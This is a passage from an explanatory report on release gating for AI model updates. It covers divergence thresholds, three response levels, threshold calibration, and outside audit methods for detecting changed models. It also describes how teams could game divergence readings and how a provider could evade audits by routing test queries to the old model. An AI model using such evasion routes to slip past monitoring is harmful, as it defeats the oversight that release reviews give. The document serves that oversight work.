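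The rule has to fix the number of samples in advance, because a team that keeps sampling until the result looks acceptable will pass too many models. Usama and Qadir simulated updates that changed 2% of answers, the limit their test was checking. When they recalculated a standard bound after every five samples, the test wrongly passed 33% of these updates instead of the intended 5%. A test designed for continuous checking wrongly passed 3.3% of them.

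The developer also needs to know how much the reading varies when the model hasn't changed. Usama and Qadir reran their two main models with the prompts grouped differently for processing, which slightly alters the arithmetic. This changed 0.7% and 0.95% of multiple-choice answers, and the substance of 11% to 21% of open-ended chat responses. A trigger that compared finished texts would have to allow for that much noise. Divergence should be less affected, because both models score the same text.

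### Three levels of response

| Level | When it applies | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Every candidate | The developer stores the readings, prompts, responses and log-probabilities | Release engineer |
| Re-evaluate | An upper limit crosses a threshold | Evaluators repeat the safety evaluations and read the responses with the highest divergence | Evaluation lead |
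| Escalate | A reading is higher than any good past update's, or evaluators cannot explain the change | Release stops until the official gives a written decision | Official with power to halt release |

Logging every candidate, including those never released, gives the developer the data for later calibration. It also lets a reviewer see how many versions a team tried before one passed.

At the second level, evaluators should read responses from both versions side by side to find what changed, starting with the prompts and groups where divergence rose most. Repeating the old evaluations is not enough, because the GPT-4o update had already passed its usual checks and would probably have passed them again. Evaluators can write a new evaluation for any new pattern they find, but if they find only a new layout or greeting, they can record that and let the release continue.

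Escalation needs someone whose decision the product team cannot overrule. If that decision must be in writing, somebody has to say why an unexplained change is acceptable.

### Whether a low reading should excuse review

Under a one-way rule, a high divergence reading adds a review and a low reading changes nothing, so every model still goes through its normal evaluations. Under a two-way rule, a low reading also lets the model skip some of those evaluations. The two-way rule saves work, but it is safe only if low divergence rules out serious harm.

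The earlier bound for bounded errors provides such a guarantee. Applied to harm, as in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), it limits the rise in the rate of harm to √(KL/2). Guaranteeing a rise of at most one percentage point requires a mean divergence of at most 0.0002 nats per response. Preference tuning commonly moves a model by several nats, more than 10,000 times as much.

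The evidence on missed alarms also counts against the two-way rule. The once-in-a-million behaviour described earlier, at 0.082 nats, would fall below any practical threshold. In the fine-tuning runs by Sabbaghi and colleagues, safety declined before helpfulness collapsed.

Usama and Qadir provide the best evidence for trusting a low divergence reading. They used divergence on one set of questions to calculate a likely upper limit on the share of answers that each variant would change. This limit was below 10% for 99 variants, and 93 of those changed fewer than 5% of answers on a separate set. That is a good result for screening, but the other six exceeded 5%, and even a 5% change could include all the harmful answers. They present the calculation as a way to decide whether a candidate is worth auditing, and say it does not replace the audit.

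These errors do much less harm under the one-way rule. If the trigger misses a bad model, the model still goes through the same evaluations as it would have without a trigger. The remaining risk is that evaluators become less careful when they see a low reading. A developer can reduce this risk by withholding the reading until the evaluators have finished their normal work.

### Calibrating the thresholds

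To choose the thresholds, the developer needs past checkpoints whose outcomes are known. Reviewers decide what counts as a bad outcome, for example a fault that would have stopped a release, and classify each checkpoint without seeing its divergence. The developer then applies the full rule to every checkpoint at different thresholds and compares the errors.

Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so 200 checkpoints from eight runs contain much less information than 200 separate updates. The developer should choose thresholds on some runs and test them on others. Bad examples will probably be scarce. The developer can make more by training too long or on a faulty reward, but deliberate failures may be easier to detect than accidental ones.

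*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) shows how uncertain thresholds can be when they are set from few examples. The paper's tool measures how clearly a model's internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A score above 3.5 is a pass, 2 to 3.5 is a warning, and anything lower is critical. Messenger tested it on 14 models, setting the thresholds on 13 and classifying the remaining one each time. This gave the right result for 10 of the 14, or 71%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 92%. The scores were also imprecise, with a typical confidence interval 3.4 units wide, more than twice the width of the warning band.

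#### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 200 past checkpoints, of which 10 are bad. A divergence threshold of 8 nats flags 6 of the bad checkpoints and 19 of the 190 good ones. The developer reviews 25 checkpoints, of which 24% are bad, and misses 4 bad ones.

The trigger is much better than choosing checkpoints at random, since 25 random reviews would include only 1.25 bad checkpoints on average. But 4 of the 175 unflagged checkpoints are bad, or 2.3%, compared with 5% overall. A checkpoint with a low reading is roughly half as likely to be bad as the average checkpoint, which is a weak reason to skip its evaluation.

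The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold or adding a second measurement, such as an independent judge's score. The second measurement flags half of the bad checkpoints and 10% of the good ones, and its errors are independent of the first's.

| Rule | Bad flagged | Good flagged | Reviews | Reviews justified | Bad missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence above 6 nats | 8 | 48 | 56 | 14% | 2 |
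| Divergence above 8 nats | 6 | 19 | 25 | 24% | 4 |
| Divergence above 12 nats | 3 | 4 | 7 | 43% | 7 |
| Above 8 nats or flagged by the judge | 8 | 36 | 44 | 18% | 2 |
| Above 8 nats and flagged by the judge | 3 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 7 |

Lowering the threshold from 8 to 6 nats adds 31 reviews and flags two more bad models. That is justified if avoiding the release of one bad model is worth more than about 15 reviews, assuming the reviews find the faults. Adding the judge flags the same number of bad models with 12 fewer reviews.

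The advantage disappears if both measurements miss the same models. If the judge flagged only bad checkpoints that divergence had already flagged, it would add 17 false alarms and catch nothing new. The second measurement should therefore have different weaknesses. Even measuring internal activity may not help, because one model in Messenger's test clearly passed with a score of 5.45 but complied with 97% of harmful requests.

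With only 10 bad cases, these detection rates are very uncertain. Catching 6 of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, and even a trigger that caught all 10 might miss up to 31% of bad models in the long run. To show with 95% confidence that a trigger catches at least 95% of bad models, a developer would need to test it on 59 bad cases without a miss. The false-alarm rate is better known, at 6% to 15%, because it comes from 190 cases.

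The share of justified reviews also depends on how common bad models are. If they make up 1% of real release candidates instead of 5%, only about 6% of the reviews the same trigger prompts are justified. Reviewers may then start to dismiss its alarms.

Once the trigger is in use, new data can make it look better than it is. If only flagged models receive a thorough review, the developer will record any bad models the trigger missed as good. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged models corrects for this, but a small sample may not include any bad models. A random sample of 20 of the 175 unflagged checkpoints has only a 39% chance of including any of the 4 bad ones.

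### Incentives to lower the number

A threshold that can delay a release gives teams a reason to lower the measured divergence. They could penalise divergence on the test prompts during training, ask for a more recent reference model, or choose prompts on which the model hardly changes. They could also submit several similar checkpoints and release the one that passes. Some of this might be well meant, since a penalty on divergence can prevent unnecessary changes.

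An experiment by Usama and Qadir shows that training can improve a divergence reading without stabilising the model as a whole. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school-level maths problems and tried to preserve its other behaviour by penalising divergence on multiple-choice questions. The table shows how much the model's answers changed outside mathematics.

| Penalty on divergence | Multiple-choice answers changed | Written answers changed in substance |
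|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| On multiple-choice questions | 1.8% | 29.4% |
| On multiple-choice and written questions | 1.8% | 12.3% |

The penalty in the second row nearly halved the change on multiple-choice questions, but the model still changed almost three in ten written answers. A trigger that used only multiple-choice questions would have missed those changes. The last row shows that a broader penalty can preserve much more of the model's behaviour. A reviewer therefore needs to know which prompts the team used in training, and the trigger should include kinds of prompt that the team did not use.

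Withheld prompts are the main safeguard. A separate group should choose them, run the measurements and tell the training team only whether the candidate needs review. Even this gradually reveals information about the prompts, because the team can adjust each candidate according to whether the last one passed. Usama and Qadir's guarantees for a series of updates require fresh test data once test results have influenced earlier releases, unless the test becomes stricter. The developer could replace part of the prompt set at each release and keep the rest for comparison.

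The developer can publish a hash of the rule before training starts so that others can detect later changes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. Usama and Qadir use one to lock in the inputs that an update should affect. The same method could lock in the prompts, reference, estimator and thresholds without revealing the prompts. It would not stop a team from choosing easy prompts, so somebody outside the team still has to approve the choice.

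A fixed reference has to be kept available as well as named in the rule. The developer should archive its weights, tokeniser and system prompt, and give control of the archive to the group that runs the measurements. That group should also record every candidate a team submits, including those that fail.

### What an outside auditor would need

To calculate divergence, an auditor needs the probabilities that both models give to the same text, but public interfaces rarely provide them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 23% of the model endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, returned log-probabilities. Those covered only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If the new model chooses a token to which the old model gives a low probability, the old model's list may omit it,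 and such tokens contribute most to the divergence.

An auditor could instead supply prompts for the developer to run on both models in a secure setting, and receive the responses and log-probabilities. The auditor would then not need a copy of the model, but would need hashes of both models' weights to confirm that the tested version is the one the developer releases and that the reference has not changed since the last test.

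After release, an auditor with ordinary access can test whether a model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of responses by how often their tokens or characters match at each position. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a provider's responses look typical of a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the first method needs only responses, while the rank-based test also needs the trusted copy's internal scores for each token. An auditor can therefore use the rank-based test only for models whose weights they have.

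Other methods look for changes in a single token. Log-probability tracking sends a one-letter prompt and compares the average log-probabilities of the possible next tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) instead finds prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the auditor can see this from the responses alone.

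| Method | Samples per test | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing responses | 25 prompts, 10 responses each | Detected a median of 77% of compressed or watermarked models, with 5% false alarms |
| Rank-based test | 100 prompts, 1 response each | Detected fine-tuning within one pass through 500 examples, but mostly missed 8-bit compression, with 5% false alarms |
| Log-probability tracking | 1 prompt, 10 responses | AUC of 0.915 |
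| Near-tied tokens | 5 prompts, 3 responses each | AUC of about 0.9 |

AUC is the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, so AUC alone does not determine it. For example, if two tokens are exactly tied, three responses will all be the same a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. Using five prompts makes this kind of error much rarer.

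These tests can detect very small amounts of fine-tuning. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step, and comparing responses to Wikipedia prompts revealed that a Llama model had been briefly trained on code. Tracking log-probabilities hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

In commercial services, log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes in 189 endpoints over more than four months, and the method based on near-tied tokens flagged eight in 53 endpoints over 23 days. One of the eight matched a provider's public notice that it had substituted another model. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the rest were real, so the false-alarm rates in these field tests are unknown.

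A provider could try to evade an audit by recognising the test queries and sending them to the old model. One-letter prompts are easy to recognise, so Zhu and colleagues used prompts from real conversations. They did not test their method against a provider who knew exactly how it worked.

None of these tests shows whether a change is harmful. Software and hardware updates can trigger them, and the distance between two models' responses to coding problems was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). The tests are most useful for checking the developer's records. If a test detects a change with no matching entry in the release log, the auditor can ask what changed and whether anyone measured its divergence. A test that finds no change is weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examined unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that such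 a result applies only to the samples tested and does not certify that the provider is serving the right model.
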